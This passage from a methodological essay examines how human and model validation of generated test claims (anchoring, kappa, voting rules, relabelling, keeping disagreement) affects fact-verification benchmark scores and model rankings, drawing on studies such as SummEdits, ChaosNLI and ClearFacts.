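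Comparisons can be misleading when a project records what annotators saw but doesn't control it. *GEB-Bench* (2026) tests whether models recognise abstract structures in images and texts. People chose the intended label 86.1% of the time when it was hidden, but only 60.0% of the time after it had appeared on screen. If annotators revealed the label mainly for items that puzzled them, those items would have had low agreement anyway, and the gap would not be evidence against anchoring.

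Annotators can first give a blind verdict, which protects against anchoring, and then see the planted error, which helps them catch what they overlooked. Any change of verdict is recorded. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) used an annotator to check a model's verdicts on answers with accompanying reasoning. The annotator saw the evidence but not the model's verdict or the experimental condition. The model had accepted ten answers whose reasoning the researchers had corrupted, and the annotator accepted only one of them.

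A project can also measure anchoring after the review. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models flagged 363 doubtful labels and highlighted possible answers, and people then corrected 211 of them. The paper suggests repeating some reviews without highlights to see how much the highlights influenced the result.

None of these experiments tested the exact situation of a validator who sees a planted error in a false claim, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But a blind first verdict is little trouble compared with a test set full of wrong labels.

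### What an agreement figure means

Projects usually report either how often two annotators agreed or their kappa, which corrects that rate for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators judge 200 claims. Both pass 160, both fail 10, and each fails 15 that the other passes. They agree on 170 claims, or 85%.

Each annotator passes 175 claims, or 87.5%. If they passed claims at random at that rate, they would still agree on

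0.875² + 0.125² = 78.1%

of them. Kappa is therefore

(0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is so low because the annotators often disagreed about which claims to fail. Each failed 25 claims, but they had only 10 of these in common. The 85% agreement comes mostly from claims that both annotators passed.

With the same 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.70 if both annotators had passed the same 85 claims and failed another 85. Jev-ToM reports a kappa of 0.77 with 85.6% agreement, while one comparison in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had a kappa of only 0.54 with 84.2% agreement.

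Kappa also changes with the share of bad claims, even if the annotators' error rates stay the same. The next table assumes that each annotator misses 20% of bad claims and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Share of bad claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 80% | 0.38 |
| 3% | 82% | 0.13 |

As the bad claims become rarer, agreement rises and kappa falls. A low kappa after a good automatic screen therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, and comparing kappas between projects can mislead. Publishing the four counts would avoid most of the confusion. Even a high kappa doesn't rule out flaws in the instructions that all the annotators shared, and the same limit applied to CoDEx's second check.

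### Combining several verdicts

With the same two annotators, a project could keep only the claims that both accept. Both would wrongly accept a bad claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But both would accept a good claim only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the project would lose 19% of its good claims.

The table compares this rule with others, for 1,000 claims of which 150 are bad.

| Rule for keeping a claim | Bad claims kept | Good claims lost | Bad share of the final set |
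|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator passes it | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Both of two pass it | 4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| At least one of two passes it | 36% | 1% | 6.0% |
| At least two of three pass it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Requiring two annotators to both approve each claim is usually the best choice, because a language model can easily replace rejected claims. The exception is a set of claims selected for difficulty, where good claims are scarce and annotators probably reject the hardest ones most often. For such a set, requiring approval from two out of three annotators is a reasonable compromise. This takes about 2.2 judgments per claim if the third annotator sees only the claims on which the first two disagree.

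The table is optimistic because annotators tend to miss the same claims. If two annotators each catch only 31% of conceptual errors, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, both will miss such an error 48% of the time even if their misses are independent. Adding a third person with the same background helps less than adding one who knows the subject. But experts can still apply different standards, as Gill and colleagues found when their annotators and the author accepted different items.

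Majority voting also does not help remove ambiguous claims. If half of all readers would pass a claim, a majority vote passes it half the time, whether there are three readers or 101. Requiring a unanimous pass lowers this to 25% with two readers and 12.5% with three.

### SummEdits and MUCH

SummEdits, a test set from 2023, avoids much of this trouble by giving its edits no intended label. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, describe three steps:

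1. An annotator checks that a summary is well written and consistent with its document, and drops it otherwise.
2. A language model makes many small edits to the summary, some of which change its meaning.
3. The same annotator labels each edited version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline.

The project discards the borderline cases, about 6% of the edited summaries. An edit that leaves the summary correct produces a "consistent" item, so true summaries don't have to be removed. About 37% of the final 6,348 items are of this kind.

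The annotators had already read the document and could see what the edit had changed, so the work went quickly. It took around 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or 47 cents per item. Laban and colleagues estimate that an older method, in which annotators spent 30 minutes on each sample, would have cost twenty times as much.

The human score of 90.9% comes from annotators who had checked the original summary, while GPT-4 scored 82.4% without seeing it. GPT-4 scored 88.9% when the prompt included the original summary, so most of its apparent gap to human performance came from having less information.

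At least a fifth of the items in each subject area had more than one annotator. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 after removing every item that any annotator had called borderline. Much of the rise comes from the removal rule itself, because when one annotator chooses "borderline" and another doesn't, the rule drops that disagreement from the count. Laban and colleagues take the rise as proof that removing borderline cases matters.

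In the blind audit in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, two annotators agreed on 88% of 50 items (kappa 0.77). Excluding the items labelled "unclear" raised agreement to 93.6% (kappa 0.87). These percentages fit 44 agreements out of 50 and 44 out of 47, which would mean that the rise came entirely from dropping three items on which the annotators disagreed.

MUCH is less circular, because models chose which items to remove. Small models answered factual questions, and a program split the answers into claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labelled each claim as correct or incorrect, using extracts from a Wikipedia page. Dentan and colleagues first allowed a neutral label, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. Instead, they kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all its claims. This removed about 24% of the answers and 39% of the claims. The share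 of claims was higher because longer answers failed more often.

Two people labelled 511 claims from before filtering and 865 from after it. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.797 before filtering and 0.922 after. The samples were different, but the rise is probably too large to be due to chance.

Nothing in the description suggests that the annotators or their instructions had improved, so selection probably accounts for nearly all of the rise. If chance agreement was about the same in both samples, the share of disputed claims fell by roughly 60%, which would mean that about three quarters of all the disputes were in the 39% of claims that the filter removed. The filter was therefore fairly good at finding claims that people dispute, even though it didn't use the human labels.

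But the rise doesn't show that the remaining gold labels are right. Each of the two people disagreed with the models' labels about twice as often as with the other person's labels (their kappas with the models were 0.821 and 0.848). Claims that both models misjudged in the same way also passed the filter. Dentan and colleagues call the automatic labels a "silver standard" and published the human labels separately.

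### Discarding, rewriting, relabelling or keeping

The easiest way to deal with an ambiguous claim is to discard it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing so. Items with no stable best answer may be acceptable in training data, where errors average out, but they are poor test items because each label is treated as the truth when models are ranked.

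Discarding claims may remove the most interesting ones, but a test maker can often rewrite them instead. In the invented drug trial, the ambiguous "Most patients responded to the drug" could become "More than half of the 60 patients on the drug improved". The new claim is still narrowly false, since exactly half improved, but it is no longer ambiguous.

The best evidence for rewriting comes from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs for studying ambiguity. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence establishes the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called *natural language inference*. About 35% of the pairs have more than one correct label, and each of those labels comes with a rewritten sentence that makes the reading explicit. For example, "John and Anna are married"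 can mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. The claim that they are not a couple is false on the first reading but could be true or false on the second.

Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.12 (using a version of kappa that allows for more than two annotators). When they judged the rewritten versions, kappa rose to 0.67. This rise reflects a real gain in agreement, because the same people judged clearer versions of the same pairs and the researchers kept the disputed ones.

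Rewriting an ambiguous claim to make it more explicit may also make it easier to reject, and the new version needs its own check. Language models were also poor at this kind of rewriting in 2023, when crowdworkers accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts to separate the possible meanings. Current models are presumably much better, but a model that misses an ambiguity when writing a claim may miss it again when revising.

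Relabelling suits accidentally true claims better than ambiguous ones. For example, if "At least a quarter of participants improved" was meant to be false but turns out to be true, it can be kept as a hard true claim, because a verifier has to add up two groups to accept it.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) cleaned 1,749 items from 14 older test sets by relabelling some and discarding others. Their automatic screen flagged 344 items where a model's answer differed from the gold label and three LLM judges approved the model's reasoning. Two of the researchers then read the reasoning for each flagged item and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they changed the label if they agreed the reasoning was correct and kept it if they agreed the reasoning was incorrect. They classed the other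 flagged items as ambiguous.

In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items. After a second look at many of the disputed items, 117 items were classed as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as model errors. The annotators always read a model's argument against the existing label but never a matching argument for that label, so anchoring may have inflated the number of changed labels.

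The ambiguous items went into a separate set called GrayFacts. In 38% of them, the main problem was incomplete or indirect information in the document, and in 30% it was wording with several meanings. Another 20% required outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and in 10% the problem was precision or rounding. Many of these look fixable, for example by writing out the club's name or putting "about" before a rounded number.

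A project can also keep ambiguous claims and mark them as ambiguous. Zhai and colleagues did this with the uncertain questions from Humanity's Last Exam, documenting them so that other experts could resolve them. A more ambitious option is to use the full distribution of human judgments as the gold label.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, made the best-known case for this with ChaosNLI. They collected 100 new judgments for each of 4,645 items. On each of the 3,113 items that came from SNLI and a similar collection, MNLI, only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the gold label.

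The majority label from the 100 new annotators differed from the original majority label in 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, three of the five original annotators decided that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the new ones said that this didn't follow. Such reversals are expected when a panel is small. If 60% of people favour one of two labels, a majority of a five-person panel will favour the other 32% of the time.

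For other items, people still disagreed after more judgments were collected. One item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and people split evenly on whether this means the person is "falling to safety". Nie and colleagues argue that a single gold label misrepresents such items, and that models should have to predict the distribution of people's judgments. Models from 2020 were nearly perfect on the items that people agreed about, but barely better than guessing on the most disputed ones.

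To detect careless annotators, Nie and colleagues included controls, about 10% of the items, on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. They blocked anyone who got too many of these wrong. They could not use agreement on the other items because they wanted to measure disagreement. Any validation project could mix in obviously good and obviously bad claims in the same way.

People who choose different labels may still see the same meanings in a sentence. For AmbiEnt, Liu, Wu and colleagues also showed the crowdworkers possible interpretations of each ambiguous sentence, and on average 93.7% of the workers accepted all the correct ones. If so, a 60–40 split between labels describes how people guess when forced to choose one. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose that systems should detect an ambiguity and identify its type before deciding what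 follows.

A spread of labels can also contain mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating these from legitimate differences. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation.

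By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors. Much of the variation remained, since the items still had 1.5 labels each on average. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew the labels they had rejected themselves, and to 0.69 when labels were removed based on the other annotators' rejections instead. Part of this rise is again automatic, because the procedure deletes labels that people reject.

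The definition lets the original annotator decide whether a label is an error, which can produce odd results. In one item, the text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the claim is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, so it counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators found the annotator's explanation sensible. A label with a bad explanation can also avoid being counted as an error if a stubborn annotator stands by it.

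The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or 20 minutes of work per item, compared with under a minute and a half for SummEdits. For a large set of generated claims, the method would be practical only for those on which the first annotators disagree. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models can write and validate the explanations instead.

Supporters of keeping disagreement reply that errors cause only a small part of it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between model answers, in which people disagreed on over 30% of the items and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. I doubt that the figure applies to claims about a document, because such a claim usually has a right verdict once its meaning is clear, whereas people can prefer different answers without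 either being wrong.

A model can also be scored on how closely it predicts the spread of people's answers. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), the Learning with Disagreements competitions measure the distance between the predicted and observed distributions. If people split 60–40 and a model predicts 90–10, the Manhattan distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such scores measure how closely a model matches people, but not whether it makes good decisions.

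That objection is especially strong for hard negatives, which are meant to contain errors that people overlook. Suppose that 30% of annotators reject "At least a quarter of participants improved" because they forget to add the two groups. A verifier that assigns the claim a 100% probability of being true would then lose points for not predicting their mistake.

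## How removing bad claims changes scores and rankings

### The score on negatives

Suppose that a share *e* of the negatives in a test set is accidentally true. A verifier rejects a share *a* of the valid negatives, which is its real accuracy on them, and wrongly rejects a share *r* of true claims. Every rejection counts as correct, so the measured score is

(1 − e)a + er = a − e(a − r).

The loss is therefore *e* times the difference between the two rejection rates. A verifier that rejects every false claim and no true ones loses the most, and one that rejects true and false claims equally often loses nothing. The table shows five invented verifiers.

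| Verifier | Rejects valid negatives | Rejects true claims | Score if e = 5% | Score if e = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 90.5 | 81.5 |
| Strict | 92% | 30% | 88.9 | 82.7 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The careful verifier is better than the strict one in both respects, but the strict one scores higher once *e* exceeds about 11%. In general, a verifier with a lower *a* and a higher *r* overtakes another if *e* times the difference in *r* exceeds (1 − *e*) times the difference in *a*. Bad labels can therefore lower every score without changing the ranking if the verifiers are about equally strict.

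Under this formula, a verifier that never rejects a true claim can score at most 1 − e, so any verifier that scores higher must be rejecting some true claims.

### Consistency suffers more

A perfect model fails a whole contrast set if one item has a wrong label. If each of the *k* items in a set has a wrong label with probability *e*, independently of the others, the model's consistency is (1 − e)^k.

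| Wrong labels | One item | Two items | Four items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 95.0 | 90.3 | 81.5 | 66.3 |
| 15% | 85.0 | 72.3 | 52.2 | 27.2 |

With four items per set and 5% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 81.5% on consistency. An imperfect model also loses more consistency than accuracy. If it judges 90% of items correctly and there are only two possible labels, the wrong labels lower its accuracy from 90% to 86% and its consistency from 65.6% to 54.7%.

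These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic. Edits of the same pivot share its wording, so one vague phrase may spoil several items in a set and leave other sets intact. If all the wrong labels fell in the same few sets, a perfect model would reach 95%. The pivot may also come from a well-checked test set. If only the three edited items had errors, a perfect model would reach 85.7%.

### The reasoning-graph gap without the filter

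Liu and colleagues published scores only for the claims that their reviewer kept, so nobody outside the project knows how much the review changed the results. But the counts limit how large the change could have been. On clinical trials, GPT-5.4 rejected 94.1% of the ordinary negatives and 88.7% of the hard ones (180 of 203), a gap of 5.4 points. The reviewer had discarded another 39 claims. The table shows what the gap would have been on all 242, calculated under different assumptions about those 39.

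| Share of the 39 that GPT-5.4 would have rejected | Score on 242 claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.5 | 3.6 |
| 88.7%, as for the hard negatives that were kept | 88.7 | 5.4 |
| Half | 82.4 | 11.7 |
| 19.8%, as for ordinary true claims | 77.6 | 16.5 |
| None | 74.4 | 19.7 |

Most of the 39 were ambiguous and fewer were true, so a middle value seems most likely. The review may have halved the gap, but it could also have left it almost unchanged.

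The order of the models is just as uncertain. GPT-5.4 correctly rejected five more of the 203 claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude would have taken the lead if it had rejected six more of the 39. Even the best and worst of the eight models differed by only 31 claims.

The reviewer also checked only the hard negatives. If 2% of the ordinary negatives were accidentally true, GPT-5.4's real accuracy on them would be about 95.6%, and the published gap of 5.4 points would be 1.5 points too small. A project can avoid this guesswork by publishing the discarded claims and the scores on them.

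### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues published scores from before and after cleaning. They corrected the 117 mislabelled items and moved the 159 ambiguous ones to GrayFacts. This left 1,590 of the original 1,749 items, which they called ClearFacts.

Together, the two groups make up 16% of the items. Seo and colleagues warn that this isn't an error rate for the original test sets, because a language model had already removed about 42% of the statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The 16% also includes only errors the screen found, since nobody read the 1,405 items it hadn't flagged.

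The verifiers had to decide whether a document supports a statement. Scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. MiniCheck is a small model trained for this task, and the others are general-purpose models that received only an instruction.

| Verifier | Original items and labels | Ambiguous items removed (estimate) | Labels also corrected | Rank: before / after |
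|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 81 | 86.0 | 1 / 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 77 | 81.2 | 2 / 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 78 | 85.4 | 3 / 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 76 | 82.9 | 4 / 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 75 | 81.7 | 5 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 74 | 81.2 | 6 / 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 73 | 79.5 | 7 / 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 71 | 78.1 | 8 / 8 |

A ninth verifier, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked last both times. The middle column shows weighted averages of scores that Seo and colleagues published for groups of source datasets. Their "before" scores for these groups fit the overall results only if those scores already exclude the ambiguous items.

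Every score rose, by 7.8 to 12.7 points. MiniCheck gained the least and fell from second place to fifth. Its exact rank is uncertain because it is level with Qwen2.5 to one decimal place and half a point behind R1-Llama, and each score has a standard error of about a point. Its fall relative to o1, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 behind, is more convincing.

The estimates suggest that removing ambiguous items alone would have put only o1 ahead of MiniCheck. The two R1 models overtook MiniCheck because of the corrected labels. This matters because relabelling depends more on the reviewers' judgment than removal does.

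*Kendall's tau* measures how similar two rankings are. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 36 pairs formed by the nine verifiers, 33 kept their order and three reversed, so tau is (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83.

### The negatives were the problem

Cleaning reduced the "not attributable" items, the negatives, from 869 to 693, while the "attributable" items grew from 872 to 897. (The published starting totals are slightly too low, since the counts for the 14 test sets add up to 873 and 876.) For the attributable group to grow despite any removals, at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed a negative to attributable.

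The source of the negatives made a large difference. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of negatives fell from 47 to 21. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it rose from 45 to 47, and only one item was ambiguous.

CoverBench makes some of its negatives from models' wrong answers. Of the 131 CoverBench negatives in this sample, 32 were removed, so at least 24% were mislabelled or ambiguous, according to Seo and colleagues' reviewers. The ten-item checks by CoverBench's makers could easily have missed an error rate of this size.

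### Does cleaning favour models like the ones that flagged the items?

Reviewers saw an item only if at least one of four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) had given it a different label. Each correction therefore changed the label to match at least one of these models, and a wrong label stayed if all four had given the same one. This could unfairly favor verifiers that resemble the four models.

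Seo and colleagues sensibly left the four models out of the ranking. By the same kind of estimate as in the table, correcting the labels moved o3-mini from about two points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one point ahead.

But it's only a partial remedy, because other models can give the same verdicts. The corrections raised the scores of the four flagging models by about 7 points each, those of o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the larger Qwen and Llama models by 6.4 to 7.0 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.7, and MiniCheck's by 3.9. Models from the same companies as the flagging models gained no more than the Qwen models. The corrections therefore don't appear to favor particular model families, but most general models gained more than MiniCheck.

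The general models may have been right about those items. Or the reviewers may have been anchored, since they saw only the models' side of the argument. Still, they rejected the model's reasoning in 68 cases. In 47% of those cases the model had missed a detail of the statement, and in 37% it had misread the evidence.

The results on GrayFacts show the effect of the selection more clearly. Scored against the original labels, o1 got 9.4, Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5 and MiniCheck got 30.9. The selection alone could produce this order, because an item entered GrayFacts only if a strong model had disagreed with its label. Similar models will therefore disagree with most of the labels, and a weaker or different model will do better. Seo and colleagues found the order unintuitive and suggested that test sets label ambiguous cases by different conventions.

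The prompt also affected which items the models flagged. GPT-4o accepted about 85% of the GrayFacts claims with the plain instruction used for flagging, but about 62% when the prompt included nine worked examples. Flagging with the longer prompt would probably have sent reviewers fewer doubtful negatives.

Reading a random sample of unflagged items would show how many errors the screen missed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* suggests this check for its own corrections. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that 81% of the items flagged by a detector based on models' answers were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Seo and colleagues found a similar rate among their flagged items, 80% (276 of 344). If 3% of their 1,405 unread items were also bad, about 42 bad items would remain in ClearFacts.

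### Older evidence on rankings

Researchers had studied how wrong labels affect rankings well before people used language models to write test items. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. They confirmed about half the suspected errors. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches.

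Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, the two test sets where the researchers compared models, despite the paper's title. But the rankings were fragile. On the mislabelled images, larger models' predictions matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models' did, and the correct labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned systematic mistakes that the training and test labels shared.

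Northcutt and colleagues then raised the share of mislabelled images and scored the models against the corrected labels. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 after an increase of 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5 points reversed the ranking of another pair of models. Unchecked generated claims can easily have error rates that high.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, found much larger changes in a test of matching captions with images. The original test, MS-COCO Caption, counted one image as correct for each caption and all others as wrong. But a caption such as "A herd of zebras standing together in the field" fits many photographs. The researchers had five models propose matches and crowdworkers judge them. The average number of correct images per caption rose from 1 to 8.5, so the original test had counted many correct images as wrong.

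They then compared how the original and new tests ranked 25 models. Tau between the two rankings was 0.47, but the metric had also changed. The new metric gives a higher score for placing all the correct matches near the top, while the old one scores only the first result. With the old metric on both tests, tau was 0.72, or 0.65 against the version of the original test with more images. The change of metric therefore accounts for much of the difference in rankings, but far from all of it.

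For example, on the same metric, a large version of CLIP beat a model called PCME 46 to 38 on the original test but lost 72 to 75 on the corrected one. PCME was one of the five models that had proposed matches, but so was a smaller version of CLIP. Chun and colleagues found that the choice of proposing model can favour some models over others, and that using several different proposing models reduces this bias.

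### Platinum benchmarks and a 2026 study

Wrong labels can also hide real mistakes. When models reach about 95% on a test, people often assume the remaining errors are the test's fault. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this by making "platinum" versions of 15 older tests, meant to be clean enough to allow a perfect score. For most of the tests, they read every sampled question that any of several models got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed.

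In a sample of 200 items from TabFact, a test made up of claims about tables, 27 were badly written and 3 were mislabelled. Removing the badly written items left 173. The flawed items caused 75% of models' errors on the original sample. Flawed items caused more than half of the errors in 8 of the 14 tests for which Vendrow and colleagues could make this comparison.

The cleaned TabFact distinguished models more clearly. o1 at its highest reasoning setting made no errors, while GPT-4o mini made 14. Newer models would presumably do better. Like ClearFacts, the method misses a bad question if every model gives the expected answer.

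The newest evidence concerns images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a test made of images that an earlier model had failed to recognise. As one would expect after such selection, many labels were wrong. Of the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo used a recent human relabelling to score 103 models in two ways:

- *Lenient scoring* accepts the newly found labels and the original one. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.
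- *Strict scoring* accepts only the labels that people found in the image. On the images where this was possible, the same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance.

The second gain is small because two effects nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26% of its previous errors but lost credit for 13% of its previous successes, in which it had named something that wasn't there. The term *er* in the formula for negatives represents the same kind of undeserved credit. A large rise after cleaning may therefore be partly due to a scoring rule that only adds credit.

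Rankings changed less than in the caption test. Tau was 0.93 with strict scoring, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam also left the order of five leading models unchanged, though it raised their scores by 8 to 11 points.

These studies suggest that removing bad items often changes scores by several points but leaves most of a ranking intact. Changes in rank tend to involve models of different kinds, such as a specialised verifier among general models. Models with nearly equal scores can also easily swap ranks, and people often care most about these comparisons.

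### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback of removing claims is a smaller sample, but the loss of precision is usually slight. Reducing Liu and colleagues' trial claims from 242 to 203 raises the standard error of GPT-5.4's score from about 2.0 to 2.2 points, while leaving the 39 claims in could have shifted the score by as much as 14 points.

A project that keeps only complete contrast sets loses a larger share of its sets than validation rejects of its items. If validation rejects 5% of the items independently, the project loses 18.5% of its four-item sets. If validation rejects 15%, it loses 48%. Replacing a rejected item is therefore much better than discarding its set.

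Very strict filtering can remove most of a test selected for difficulty. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 models had got wrong, and kept only the 444 that two separate relabellings agreed were correctly labelled and showed a single labelled object. Even a perfect score on a small clean test can't prove that a model is reliable. o1 got all 173 TabFact items right, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7%.

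Filtering may also make a test easier than it should be. After filtering, other models' accuracy on Guo's images rose from 22% to 44%, though the remaining set was still difficult. About half of their errors had been on wrongly labelled images, so much of the rise came from removing those. But the filter also removed correctly labelled images with several objects, which may be harder. ClearFacts kept the 68 items that models had misjudged, including some of the hardest valid claims. A filter based only on disagreement would have deleted them.

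The last drawback is that a clean test leaves out the ambiguous claims that verifiers will have to judge in use. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but on only 69.2% of GrayFacts. Someone choosing a verifier by its ClearFacts score would learn little about how it handles ambiguous claims. This is part of the case for keeping such claims and giving them their own label.

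A project can sometimes keep an ambiguous claim by stating what its label depends on. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* does this for Japanese claims, many of which answer questions whose answers change over time. Each label applies to a stated date and draws on a fixed list of acceptable sources. This is expensive, at about $7.50 per claim, but a verifier that receives the date no longer has to guess which date the annotators meant. The test set also keeps its "not enough information" claims, which make up 29% of the total.
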